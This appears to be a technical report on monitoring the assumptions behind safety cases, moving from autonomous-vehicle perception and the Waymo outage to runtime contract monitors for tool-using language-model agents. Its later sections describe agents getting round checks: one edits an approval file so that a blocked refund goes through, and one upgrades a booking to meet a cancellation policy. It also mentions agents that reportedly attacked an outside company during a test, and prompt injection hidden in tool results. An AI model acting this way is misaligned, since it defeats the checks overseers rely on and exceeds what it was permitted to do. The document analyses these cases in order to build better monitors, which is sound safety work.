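| No pedestrian exceeds the speed limit in M2 | The pedestrian's measured speed | Once the person is running |
| The detector stays within its violation budget | Labelled recordings | After hundreds of encounters |

A monitor can directly observe rain, the gap and the tool calls of a language-model agent. It can also warn before the assumption fails, for example when the gap is 22 metres and shrinking.

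A monitor that relies only on evidence from the learned component may miss the same things the component misses. Some driving models now explain their plans, but these explanations are not always reliable evidence. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, examined 150 explanations from Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 and the path the model planned with each. They judged a third of the explanations unreliable, mostly because the scene did not support them. One explanation cited a vehicle directly ahead that was in the next lane. Among the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match the planned path. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched.

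A mismatch is therefore a useful warning, although Yu and colleagues report that false alarms are common. Their automatic monitor checks only whether the explanation and the path agree, while people judged by hand whether the explanation was true. If the model misses a pedestrian, its explanation and path can agree even though neither accounts for that person.

A monitor detects some assumption failures too late for the system to respond. By the time it registers that a pedestrian is running faster than M2 allows, the planner may already have used up the room it needed. The design has to protect against such failures with a larger margin or a lower speed. The monitor's record is still useful afterwards because it shows how often the assumption fails.

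### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Engineers can monitor an assumption only if someone has stated it. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) surveys 104 papers on the control, verification and runtime assurance of physical systems, published between 2014 and 2024. It extracts 423 assumptions and tags them by subject, some with several tags. Of the 637 tags, 53.8 per cent concern the mathematical model, such as its structure or how faithfully it represents the real system, and 8.5 per cent concern sensing and perception. Assumptions about neural networks are rarely stated, and those that are mostly describe properties set in training, such as a limit on how sharply the output can change.

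Safety proofs in this literature therefore often include no written assumptions about the cameras or the network. Anyone who wants to monitor those assumptions has to work out from the proof what it needs, such as how late an image may arrive or how many frames the detector may miss. The survey cites a good example to follow by Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay, whose proof assumes that at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. A monitor can check that with a counter. Engineers could write the misperception patterns of Salay and colleagues in the same form, though the monitor would need a second sensor to distinguish a missed car from an empty road.

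The survey also found that many safety guarantees hold only from certain starting states. A monitor should check that the system is in one of these states before the software takes control. In the lane-keeping example, the proof requires the car to start within 0.8 metres of the lane centre, so the software should not engage if the car has drifted further than that.

These figures describe published research, and industrial practice may differ. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they may have counted some assumptions about sensing under their broadest modelling tag, and that researchers may have left others out of their papers to save space.

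### Monitors built from generated assumptions

Păsăreanu and colleagues compute the missing perception assumption from the controller and the vehicle model. For TaxiNet, the network that helps keep an aircraft on a taxiway, the resulting assumption can run as a monitor that reads only the network's estimates.

Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight, and the network wrongly estimates that it is to the left. The controller turns right, and in the model the aircraft moves into the right-hand band, pointing right. The monitor follows the same model and switches to the state for that position, where it accepts only the three estimates that make the controller turn left and must reject the other six before the controller acts. Păsăreanu and colleagues used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to confirm that the model with this monitor never reaches an unsafe state.

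The monitor takes the aircraft's position from the vehicle model and never measures it. In a crosswind, the real aircraft drifts but the monitor's record doesn't show it, so the monitor may accept an estimate that has become unsafe. The vehicle model is therefore another assumption and needs its own monitor. The response to an alarm also has to be mild, because an alarm is almost certain on a long taxi and an airline could not stop the aircraft and call a tug every time.

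### Combining the confidence of several monitors

A car with several monitors needs a rule for acting on all of them together. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) first prove the system safe under assumptions joined by a logical formula, such as "the starting state is in the safe set, and the measurements fit the model". For each assumption, they then build a monitor that outputs a confidence, which is an estimate of the probability that the assumption holds. Finally, they combine the confidences according to the formula.

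A confidence is useful only if it is calibrated. When a monitor outputs 0.9, the assumption should hold about 90 per cent of the time. Raw outputs often fail this test, so Ruchkin and colleagues convert each output m into

m′ = 1 / (1 + exp(c × ln(m/(1 − m)) + d)),

and choose c and d to match how often the assumption held in a separate set of runs. They can also make the fit penalise overconfidence more heavily, because a missed alarm is more dangerous than a false one.

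If safety requires two assumptions to hold, the simplest combination is the product of the two confidences. Let e₁ and e₂ be the largest calibration errors of the two monitors. Under certain independence conditions, when the product is x and exceeds both errors, the probability that both assumptions hold is at least

(x − e₁)(x − e₂).

With calibration errors of 0.05, the bound guarantees a probability of only 0.72 when the product is 0.9, and only 0.20 when it is 0.5. The bound is pessimistic, and a team that relied on it to guarantee a probability of 0.9 would have to respond to every reading below 0.999.

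Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on a car that has to get up a hill and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. They scored the confidences by the chance that a safe case receives a higher confidence than an unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.5. For the car, the two monitors scored 0.699 and 0.674 separately, and their product scored 0.784. For the underwater vehicle, they scored 0.796 and 0.659 separately and 0.821 together. The car's combined score means that the product still ranked the unsafe case above the safe one in more than a fifth of such pairs. A Bayesian method raised the underwater score to 0.917, but it needs data from all the monitors running together, so teams can no longer develop them independently.

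The product treats failures of the two assumptions as independent. Ruchkin and colleagues consider this conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of failure, but the direction of the error depends on the formula. Suppose each assumption holds with probability 0.9, and fog breaks both while nothing else breaks either. If safety requires both, the true probability is 0.9, and the product, 0.81, is too low. If the car has redundant sensors and safety requires only one to work, independence gives 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99, but the true probability is still 0.9, so the car would be in danger ten times as often as the combined confidence implied.

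### Conformal prediction after a change of planner

Conformal prediction, which Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use to set a safety radius around pedestrians, can also set a monitor's alarm threshold. Suppose a team takes the largest error in a pedestrian's predicted position from each of 199 recorded encounters, and the 190th smallest of these errors is 1.2 metres. If the next encounter is interchangeable with the recorded ones, its largest error is equally likely to fall at any of the 200 places in the order, so it is at most 1.2 metres with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The monitor then raises an alarm whenever the prediction puts a pedestrian within 1.2 metres of the car's planned path. In general, with n recordings and an accepted miss rate α, the team sets the threshold to the error at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

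Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin use this method to illustrate the assumption that data in service follow the same distribution as the calibration data. If they no longer do, the monitor's stated confidence can't be trusted. A new planner that brakes later can violate this assumption by changing how people cross, even if the network, the weather and the city stay the same. If the prediction error then exceeded 1.2 metres in 15 per cent of encounters, the monitor would keep running, and its output would not show that the error now stayed within that limit in only 85 per cent of encounters rather than 95.

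The ratio C from the discussion of recorded data bounds how far the miss rate can rise. If the new planner makes no trace more than C times as likely as the recorded driver did, the miss rate is at most C times α. With C = 5, a team that wants a miss rate of at most 5 per cent has to calibrate for 1 per cent, which takes at least 99 recordings instead of 19. Over a whole encounter C can exceed 100, which makes the bound useless.

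The team can also count misses in service. If 15 of the first 100 encounters exceed the threshold when five were expected, the calibration has almost certainly failed. After 20 encounters, three misses when one was expected are only weak evidence, because a good calibration would produce at least three by chance about one time in 13. The team can therefore detect a bad calibration this way only after the car has driven with it for a while.

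In 2025 work on planning among people who react to the car, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues deal with the problem before deployment by widening their radius before each small policy change and then recalibrating. The monitor's alarms are also part of the policy. If the car brakes after each alarm, pedestrians respond to the braking, so developers have to collect calibration data with the monitor switched on.

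### Contracts that cover the failure

An alarm signals that an assumption has failed, but an ordinary contract doesn't specify what to do next. *Contract-based Design* (Phan-Minh, 2021) gives the example of a parking garage with robot valets. The contract assumes that every valet works at a certain speed and guarantees a maximum waiting time. If one car gets a flat tyre and its valet falls behind, the assumption fails, and the contract then allows all the other valets to stop working.

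A weaker assumption that allows for slow valets avoids this, but the garage can then guarantee only the waiting time of its slowest valet. Joining several ordinary contracts, one per situation, does not solve the problem either, because each applies only if its assumption holds for the whole trace. A trip with a dry hour and one icy bend is neither "always dry" nor "always icy", so it satisfies both contracts vacuously.

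Phan-Minh's reactive contracts allow the assumption to change during a trace. A reactive contract has four parts:

- a set of assumptions, such as "dry" and "icy";
- a set of guarantees, such as "stop within 40 metres" and "stay below 20 km/h";
- a set of contingencies, which are the sequences of assumptions that may occur, such as dry and then icy;
- a set of reactions, which pair each assumption in a sequence with the guarantee that the component owes while it holds.

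For the trip with the icy bend, the reaction is (dry, stop within 40 metres) followed by (icy, stay below 20 km/h). The definition requires the component to switch guarantees as soon as the assumption changes. It also requires that no two assumptions begin with the same state, so the first state of each phase determines which guarantee applies.

A real car cannot meet these requirements as written, because it needs time to detect ice and then to slow down. Engineers can define the phases by the monitor's output ("the monitor reports ice") instead of the road's actual condition ("there is ice"), so that the software can always determine which phase applies. They can write the second guarantee as "decelerate at 1 m/s² until below 20 km/h", which takes about 14 seconds from 70 km/h. The detection delay then falls in the dry-road phase, whose guarantee has to allow for a short stretch of undetected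 ice.

Phan-Minh tests pairs of assumptions and guarantees to find out which guarantees remain possible after a failure. For each pair, an algorithm checks whether some controller could meet the guarantee however the environment behaves within the assumption. It then orders the achievable pairs by severity, so that designers can choose a weaker guarantee for a worse failure. The method covers only listed failures, so a car also needs a default response for all others.

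### How a fallback changes the environment

A car that stops because its assumption failed becomes an obstacle for other cars. The contracts in Graebener, Phan-Minh and Murray's *Failure-Tolerant Contract-Based Design of an Automated Valet Parking System* (2021) specify how to handle such failures. A supervisor directs a planner, which sends paths to a tracking component that drives the cars. If a car breaks down, the tracking component must report this to the planner, which must inform the supervisor, and the car is then towed.

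Phan-Minh proves that every customer whose car still works eventually gets it back. The proof shows that the number of cars between the customer's car and the exit falls to zero. A detour around a broken-down car could raise that number, so the supervisor reserves space in a way that prevents this. The proof also assumes that someone eventually tows each broken-down car, but the assumption includes no deadline, which may be good enough in a garage but matters on a city street.

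On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm it is safe to go. They passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. The requests came in what Waymo calls a "concentrated spike", which created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

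In contract terms, each car's fallback assumed that someone would answer promptly. This assumption was output-dependent, because the cars' own requests caused the delay. In a hypothetical case, 30 workers who each need half a minute per request can answer 60 requests a minute. Nobody waits long when the cars send 10 a minute, but at 90 a minute the backlog grows by 30 a minute, and after 20 minutes a new request waits ten minutes. A test with one car, or with a whole fleet on an ordinary day, would not reveal this delay.

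Stanford CIS pointed out that some waiting robotaxis were also blocking others, and that clearing them might require moving particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car as independent. According to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), Waymo was still carrying passengers at 4 p.m. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted the company's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, and at 6 p.m. Waymo paused the service. Smart Cities Dive reports that the company told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves.

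A fleet-wide monitor could have used the number of unanswered requests, which is directly observable. For example, the fleet could have stopped sending cars into the affected area once the expected wait passed one minute. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) quotes Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, who wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Extra staff could handle more requests, but a large enough outage could still overwhelm them. Cyprus Mail also reports that Waymo set up its confirmation process during early deployment. The company had more than 2,500 vehicles by the end of 2025. An assumption about remote help needs to be checked again each time the fleet grows.

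Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests with a software update that lets the cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". The 7,000 crossings do not show how a car would do alone at a junction where it would previously have requested help, because they include crossings that a person had confirmed and others that the car made without requesting help. If all of them were safe and independent, they would support a failure rate below about 0.04 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, but only for that mix of crossings.

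In November 2026 Waymo paused its San Francisco service twice because of storms. The first pause followed traffic jams caused by several robotaxis that could not get through flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, the company stopped service at 4 a.m., ahead of the next storms (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). The forecast gave Waymo time to act before any car could get stuck and block a street.

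## Contracts for tool-using language-model agents

A language-model agent affects the outside world through tool calls, such as a database query, a file edit or a refund. A program placed between the agent and its tools can read each call before it runs, so a contract on tool calls is easier to monitor than one on camera images. But the agent still works in a feedback loop, because one call can change what the next one returns.

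### Predicates, formulas and automata

In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, published in September 2026, Yifeng Xiao, Johnna Liu and Pierluigi Nuzzo present ContrAgent, a framework that checks an agent's calls without using a language model to judge them. Its contracts consist of predicates, which are yes-or-no tests on a call, its arguments, its result or a running count. Xiao and colleagues divide the predicates by who decides their value:

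- The agent decides which tools it calls, with which arguments and how often.
- The environment decides tool results, user messages, permissions and the actions of other agents.

An assumption may use only environment predicates, while a guarantee may use both kinds. Temporal operators join the predicates into formulas: G means "always", F "eventually", X "at the agent's next action" and U "until". ContrAgent compiles each formula into an automaton, a finite set of states with a rule for moving between them after each action. Separate counters hold totals, such as the number of refunds so far. The automaton receives only the result of a comparison such as "at most two refunds", so it doesn't need a state for every possible total.

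Each contract has one automaton for its assumption and another for its guarantee. During a run, ContrAgent reports a failure only when no continuation could repair it. A rule that every refund must eventually be followed by a confirmation stays pending after a refund, and becomes a violation if the session ends without one. A contract is therefore in one of three conditions:

- **Idle:** the assumption has permanently failed.
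- **Fail:** the guarantee has permanently failed and the assumption has not.
- **Active:** neither has permanently failed.

ContrAgent then gives two verdicts on the whole set of contracts, one on whether any assumption failed and one on whether the agent broke any guarantee. A vacuously satisfied contract therefore appears as a failed assumption instead of a pass. In live use, ContrAgent blocks calls that break a guarantee. It can also withhold a tool result that breaks an assumption, but this does not undo what the tool has already done.

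### A refund, call by call

In the paper's refund example, the guarantee requires an approval, forbids refunds before it and limits a refund to $42. The assumption is simply "true", so it cannot fail. One way to write the guarantee is

(¬refund U approved) ∧ G(refund → amount ≤ 42).

Xiao and colleagues work through a $50 refund proposed after approval. The other steps in this table are invented.

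| Step | Proposed action | Approved yet? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the order | No | Allow |
| 2 | Refund $30 | No | Block, because no approval has occurred |
| 3 | Obtain approval | Yes | Allow |
| 4 | Refund $50 | Yes | Block, because the amount exceeds $42 |
| 5 | Refund $42 | Yes | Allow |

At step 4, "the agent calls the refund tool" is true and "the amount is at most 42" is false. No later action could repair this, so the contract fails before any money moves. ContrAgent removes the rejected call from the trace it monitors and sends the agent a message that explains why the call was blocked and may suggest the next step. The agent can then continue from the same point.

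The "until" in the formula requires the approval to happen eventually, so a session that ends without the customer ever wanting a refund counts as a violation. Adding "or no refund ever occurs" solves this, and another formula in the paper includes such a clause. The limit also applies to each call separately, so the agent could refund $42 three times. A counter that allows only one refund would prevent that.

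### Results in customer service

SOPBench tests whether an agent follows written procedures in seven areas, including banking, healthcare and hotels. Xiao and colleagues ran 40 tasks in each area with gemini-2.5-flash. Success is the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks it did not carry out.

| Method | Mean success | Mean safety |
|---|---|---|
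| No procedure given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The agent that had the procedure in its prompt refused permitted tasks too often, especially when the procedure was long. With ten or more rules, it completed only 18 per cent of them. With a weaker model, safety was 45 per cent with prompting and still 98 per cent with ContrAgent. ContrAgent's success rate fell to 68 per cent, because a monitor can stop a bad call but cannot make the agent more capable.

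ContrAgent's contracts came directly from the benchmark's structured procedures. The test therefore shows that the monitor reliably enforces correctly written rules. Writing correct rules is harder when the policy is a long prose document.

The contracts did less well in a separate check on recorded runs. They caught 75.1 per cent of 5,435 unsafe runs across 23 models, but only 54.7 per cent of the 95 from gemini-2.5-flash. At that lower rate, the live monitor would have raised safety from 32 per cent to about 69 per cent instead of 98 per cent. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to gaps in what the contracts cover, but they do not explain why the two results differ.

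The second customer-service benchmark, τ²-bench, scores only the final state of the database. Xiao and colleagues turned 37 of its policy rules into contracts and checked 4,464 recorded runs. Claude 3.7 reached the correct final state in all four attempts on 60 per cent of retail tasks, 36 per cent of airline tasks and 25 per cent of telecoms tasks. When the researchers also required every attempt to follow the procedure, all three figures fell to zero.

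One rule causes most of this drop. The policies forbid the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn, and Claude 3.7 did both in 97 to 99 per cent of its successful runs. Without that rule, the figures are 59, 26 and 19 per cent. Other violations matter more to customers. In telecoms, another model, o4-mini, broke a rule on looking up the customer's data usage before acting in 46 per cent of its successful runs. A safety case should count such violations separately from format violations.

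Xiao and Liu are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent began as a version of the company's open-source monitoring software, so an independent test would be useful. The paper states several limits. The contracts cover only what appears in tool calls, so harmful text needs another check. People reviewed the contracts that a language model helped write, and the paper does not establish that fully automatic translation would be correct. The monitor also relies on the surrounding software to report every event faithfully.

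### When the agent writes what it later reads

ContrAgent treats tool results as part of the environment, but the agent may have written the file or record that a tool reads. Suppose a shop manager approves refunds by editing a file that the agent's tools can also edit. The contract assumes that the file says "approved: yes" only if the manager has approved the refund. It guarantees that the agent issues a refund only after reading those words in the file.

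1. The agent reads the file, which says "approved: no".
2. It proposes a $40 refund. The monitor blocks the call and replies that an approval must come first.
3. The agent changes the file to "approved: yes".
4. It reads the file again and finds "approved: yes".
5. It proposes the refund again, and the monitor allows it.

The contract treats the text in the file as input from the environment, but the agent wrote that text at step 3. The assumption is therefore output-dependent, like the planner's assumption about the gap to the car ahead. The monitor does not detect that the assumption has failed, because the file contains no record of who edited it.

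In live use, a monitor with access to a separate log of the manager's decisions could withhold the false approval at step 4. In an evaluation of a recorded run, however, the contract would require nothing of the agent once the assumption failed. The evaluation would record an invalid environment and no violation by the agent, although the agent caused the failure.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case from an airline test. A customer asked to cancel two reservations. The policy allows cancellation in business class, so the agent upgraded one reservation to business class and then cancelled both. *SOTERIA* calls the upgrade a workaround that the policy does not permit. The benchmark gave the agent full credit because the final database matched the expected one, which suggests that its designers may have considered the upgrade legitimate.

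The agent in that test also skipped a required check that no flight had already been flown, and the paper's monitor would block the cancellation until the agent made this check. But the paper's two cancellation rules do not rule out the upgrade. The eligibility rule requires only that some earlier lookup showed business class, and a lookup after the upgrade would show that. A stricter rule would use the cabin class from before the agent made any changes.

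Engineers should therefore classify a tool result by who can change it, as well as by who returns it. If the agent can change a record through any of its tools, the contract needs a guarantee that the agent leaves it alone:

G ¬edit(approval file).

A rule that freezes the file after a successful check would act too late, because the agent edits it at step 3, before the check succeeds. The guarantee must also cover indirect edits, such as those made through a shell command or a request to another agent. It is safer to remove the agent's write access and keep approvals in a system it cannot reach.

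That solution still assumes that the system is out of the agent's reach, and the agent's own actions can make such an assumption false. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, its agents likely attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, so the assumption that their test was isolated from outside systems had failed.

### Replaying a run with a monitor

Developers can test a new monitor by replaying recorded runs and noting which calls it would have blocked. The replay is exact up to the first block, because until then the monitor would not have changed anything the agent received. After a block in a live run, the agent would receive a rejection message that is not in the recording, so the recording cannot show whether the agent would correct the call, try again or work around the rule.

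In the approval example, suppose a run recorded without a monitor contains only the first two steps, the lookup and the unapproved refund. In a replay, the monitor blocks the refund and the developers count one violation prevented. But in the live run above, the same block leads the agent to edit the file, and the refund goes through.

Xiao and colleagues used replay on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails, calendar entries and other tool results. ContrAgent's rules block an action with outside effects if its target came from a tool result and does not belong to the user's task. With gpt-4o, rules that were not learned from the attacks cut the attack success rate from 47.7 to 11.1 per cent.

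The calculation counts every blocked attack as stopped and every blocked legitimate task as failed. It may therefore understate the agent's usefulness, since an agent can recover from a block. It may also overstate security, because the attacker's text is still in the agent's context. If one in ten of the blocked attacks later succeeded by another route, the attack rate would be about 14.8 per cent. Developers need live runs to measure what happens after a block.

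### Offline scores and live success

Researchers who build agents for websites and phone apps often test them on recorded human demonstrations. At each recorded screen, the agent proposes an action, and the test compares it with the human's. *GUI-Libra* (2026) gives a lower bound on live success from such a score:

J ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M − η).

J is the probability of completing the task live, and H is the maximum number of steps. M is the probability that the agent chooses the demonstrated action at a recorded screen, and η is the probability that it chooses a different action that is also valid. C is the ratio used earlier to compare deployed with recorded driving, but here it compares the frequencies of single states rather than those of whole traces.

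The bound comes from adding up the chance of an invalid action at each of the H steps. That chance is 1 − M − η in the recorded states and at most C times that in live use. The proof assumes that every failed run contains at least one invalid action.

Suppose an agent doing a ten-step task matches the human 90 per cent of the time and chooses another valid action 8 per cent of the time. The bound guarantees 80 per cent success if C is 1, 40 per cent if C is 3, and nothing if C is 5. If a tester counted the other valid actions as errors, the bound would guarantee nothing even if C were 1. The bound also requires the recordings to include every state the agent reaches, but they probably do not include a screen that appears only after an unusual mistake.

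Experiments show that offline scores can be too low. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) cites an agent whose success rate rose from 12 to 36 per cent when its developers tested it online. The survey describes offline task success as a lower bound on true success, because a task may have valid solutions that nobody recorded. The bound holds only if the live site still behaves as it did in the recording. *UItron* (2025) found that the same model consistently scored higher online than offline on Chinese mobile apps. One reason is that a single failed step fails the whole task offline.

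*ElderBench* (2026) reduces this problem by recording several valid ways to complete each task and merging matching screens into a graph. An agent succeeds if it follows any recorded route to the final screen, and a click counts if it lands within 50 pixels of the recorded position. The graph still contains only the screens that people reached.

Offline scores can still be useful for comparing agents. *OpenCUA* (2025) built an offline test from 100 desktop tasks, with several acceptable actions at each step. Agents that got a larger share of steps right clearly tended to complete more tasks online when limited to 15 steps, and the relationship followed a power law. One would expect a power law if every step of a task had to succeed. With 15 independent steps, 90 per cent accuracy per step gives 21 per cent task success, and 95 per cent gives 46 per cent. The relationship may be weaker when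 agents are allowed more steps, because they have more chances to correct mistakes.

In *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), human reviewers judged web agents from early 2025 on live sites and found that most completed only about 30 per cent of the tasks. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) points out that live websites keep changing, which makes it hard to verify an agent's success automatically and to compare runs. Sandbox tests are easier to repeat, but a sandbox is simpler than the real web.

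All these scores measure task completion, so they cannot show whether an agent meets a violation budget. An agent that completes a refund by editing the approval file counts as successful offline and online.

### Errors in the agent's own context

An agent's context, the text it receives before each action, usually includes its earlier actions, so its past mistakes become part of its environment. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how such mistakes affect later ones. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge.

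If a model had a constant accuracy p at each step and never corrected itself, it would complete a task of length

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

half of the time. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, H is 69 steps. Most of the tested models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, completed fewer than half of the runs without a mistake within 15 turns. A constant accuracy of about 95.5 per cent would give the same result.

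To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial histories with a chosen share of errors. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so the length of the context caused part of the decline. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of errors increased. Larger models had the same problem. Models that reasoned before answering did not become less accurate after earlier mistakes, and they could also complete far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432.

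An offline test can hide this effect. In the data used for *GUI-Libra*, for example, each input includes the previous actions from the recorded demonstration. An agent tested this way always continues from a mostly correct history that it didn't produce, but in live use it continues from its own actions. If its contract assumes a history without errors, that assumption is output-dependent.

Developers can test a contract by repeating the experiment with their own agent. They can insert wrong calls into the history at rates of, say, 0, 5 and 20 per cent and measure how often the agent then breaks its guarantee. They should test the agent they plan to deploy, because the result for adding numbers may not carry over to refunds or file edits, and many current agents reason before acting. The history should also include rejected calls. ContrAgent deletes these from its own trace, but the agent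 still receives the rejection messages, and Xiao and colleagues do not measure whether a series of these messages makes further violations more likely.

### Checking a plan before the first call

A monitor that blocks a tool call may leave the agent stuck, for example because an earlier action cannot be reversed. Soteria, a system by He et al., is designed to reduce this problem by checking a complete plan before the agent uses any tool. A language model writes the plan as a graph in which each transition makes at most one tool call and conditions determine which branch to take. Dafny, a program verifier, then checks that every call meets the tool's requirements, that the plan cannot get stuck and that every path obeys the policy.

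One example plan looks up a reservation and cancels it if the customer booked within the last 24 hours. Dafny rejects the plan because it never checks whether a flight has already been flown. The planner receives the error and tries again, up to eight times in the main tests. For common procedures, the planner can reuse smaller plans that Dafny has already verified.

The agent may still depart from its plan, and some plans are only partly verified, so a runtime monitor also checks each call. On 207 tasks with four models, Soteria had no policy violations. No other method avoided violations on more than 93 per cent of the tasks in any set. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88 per cent of airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56 per cent for the best other method.

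The perfect compliance comes from the monitor. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, 74 per cent of tasks had no violations when the plan was unverified. Verification and reusable plans raised this to 80 per cent, and adding the monitor raised it to 100. This is expected because the monitor enforces the same formulas the researchers used to count violations. The researchers also corrected and added formulas while auditing the results, so the number of violations depends on how well the final formulas express the policy.

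The improvement in task completion is less certain for the smaller model. In five runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria completed 50.8 per cent of airline tasks without a violation. AgentSpec, a rule-based monitor, completed 48.0 per cent, and the confidence intervals overlap.

Soteria's proofs assume that each tool satisfies its contract. If a tool's result violates that contract, the monitor stops the run, so the agent cannot continue unconstrained after an assumption fails. Soteria can also require a refund amount to come from a reservation lookup. It tracks which tool supplied the value but not who last edited the record, so the approval example would pass unless someone wrote a rule against the edit.

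### Approvals the agent cannot issue

*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a monitor that keeps approvals in its own state. A trusted reviewer approves one call with its exact arguments, and the monitor uses up the approval before the tool runs. The agent may propose calls but cannot issue approvals or change the policy.

In the refund example, the reviewer would approve a $40 refund on one order. Editing the approval file would have no effect, because the monitor does not read it. The agent could not change the amount to $50 or use the approval twice, even if the first attempt failed. This prevents a retry from issuing a second refund when the first went through but its confirmation was lost. However, a refund that really failed would need a new approval.

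Agenra also tracks where arguments come from. In the paper's main example, an agent may send Alice the public fields of a private report once. The message must come from the tool that removes private fields, even if the same text is available elsewhere, and the address must match the one in a designated directory. The monitor cannot detect errors in the directory or private data that the removal tool missed.

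The program that makes these decisions has proofs checked in Lean, a proof assistant, but they do not cover the Python code that translates the policy and runs the tools. The separation between the agent and the approval system also relies on Python objects within one process, which does not isolate arbitrary Python code. An agent that can run its own code should therefore do so in a separate process.

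| | ContrAgent | Soteria | Agenra |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks in advance | Conflicts between contracts | The agent's whole plan | Changes to permissions, and possible runs up to a set length |
| What it checks at each call | Temporal rules | Tool contracts and policy rules | Data labels, origins of arguments, usage limits and approvals |
| What people must trust | The contracts and the reported events | The policy formulas and the tool contracts | The policy, reviewers, data sources and Python code |
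| Agent edits the approval file | Refund passes unless a rule forbids the edit | Refund passes unless a rule forbids the edit | Refund fails if it needs a reviewer's approval |

Engineers also have to recheck an agent's permissions when they change them. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues describe a task with two permissions, listed in this order: delete B once, and delete A once. The monitor matches each action to the first remaining permission that covers it, so the agent can delete A and then B. Suppose an engineer widens the first permission to cover either file. Deleting A now uses up that permission, and the agent can no longer delete B, which breaks a legitimate task. The agent can also now delete A twice, which is unwanted and was not possible before.

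Agenra can certify that a change keeps every previously allowed sequence of calls if the tools return the same results. On 51 changes that the researchers wrote, it certified all 21 that preserved existing tasks and none of the 30 that did not. A certified change can still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on messages to Alice from one to two preserves every old sequence but also permits a second message if the reviewer approves it.

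## Assembling the safety case and keeping it valid after retraining

The evidence in a safety case forms a tree. The claim about the whole vehicle is at the top, and a proof connects it to the component contracts. Each contract rests on another proof, on tests, or on an assumption that someone else has to justify. Once the vehicle is in service, monitor records show whether the assumptions hold. Because the branches depend on each other, replacing one component can remove the support for claims about unchanged components.

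### How ScenicProver combines evidence

*ScenicProver* builds such a tree from a program. Engineers describe the components and their contracts in an extension of Scenic, a language for generating random test scenes. Each contract then receives a probability p and a confidence c, which mean that, with confidence c, at least a share p of the traces satisfies the contract. The evidence can take three forms:

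- **Tests.** The tool simulates the system, counts the traces that satisfy the contract, and calculates a lower limit with the Clopper-Pearson formula, an exact method for pass/fail counts.
- **Proofs.** Lean 4 checks a proof that the user supplies. A valid proof gives p = 1 for any set of traces, and an invalid one gives p = 0.
- **Imported assumptions.** The user states p and c directly, for example from a supplier's specification.

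To combine two contracts, the tool uses

p = p₁ + p₂ − 1 and c = c₁ × c₂.

The first formula adds the chances of failure, as the violation budgets did, and holds even if the failures are related. The second assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. The two formulas differ little when confidence is high. For example, two results at 99.9 per cent give 99.8001 per cent if they are independent, and at least 99.8 per cent if they are not.

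The confidence c accounts only for random error in sampling the test scenes. If the simulated fog is thinner than real fog, every test may be too favourable, but c does not change. *ScenicProver* leaves the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

### The emergency-braking study

In the main case study, a car follows another and must stay more than 5 metres behind it. A radar, a laser and a camera each estimate the distance, and a filter passes on the middle value. A second filter commands full braking when that value is too small. The three sensors are simple models that add errors to the true distance, so the study does not test a real camera network.

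The study assumes that the radar's manufacturer guarantees an error of at most 0.1 metres if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and that the laser's manufacturer guarantees the same in clear weather. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are accurate, so the middle one must be too. A Lean proof covers this case, which makes up about a third of the scenes. The tool counts those scenes as passes and simulates only the rest.

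It can skip them because the weather and the other car's width are known before the run starts. A condition such as "the gap stays above 20 metres" would not allow this, because the gap depends on how the car drives.

After eight hours of testing, the tree contained these results:

| Contract | Evidence | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: distance correct to within 0.1 metres | 3,643 simulated runs with 197 violations, plus 1,876 scenes covered by the proof | 95.59% |
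| Control: full braking when the estimate is too small | Lean proof | 100% |
| Brakes: full braking reduces the speed by a set amount | Assumed | 99% |
| Speedometer: reading is exact | Assumed | 100% |
| Whole car: more than 5 metres from the car ahead | Lean proof that combines the other rows | 94.59% |

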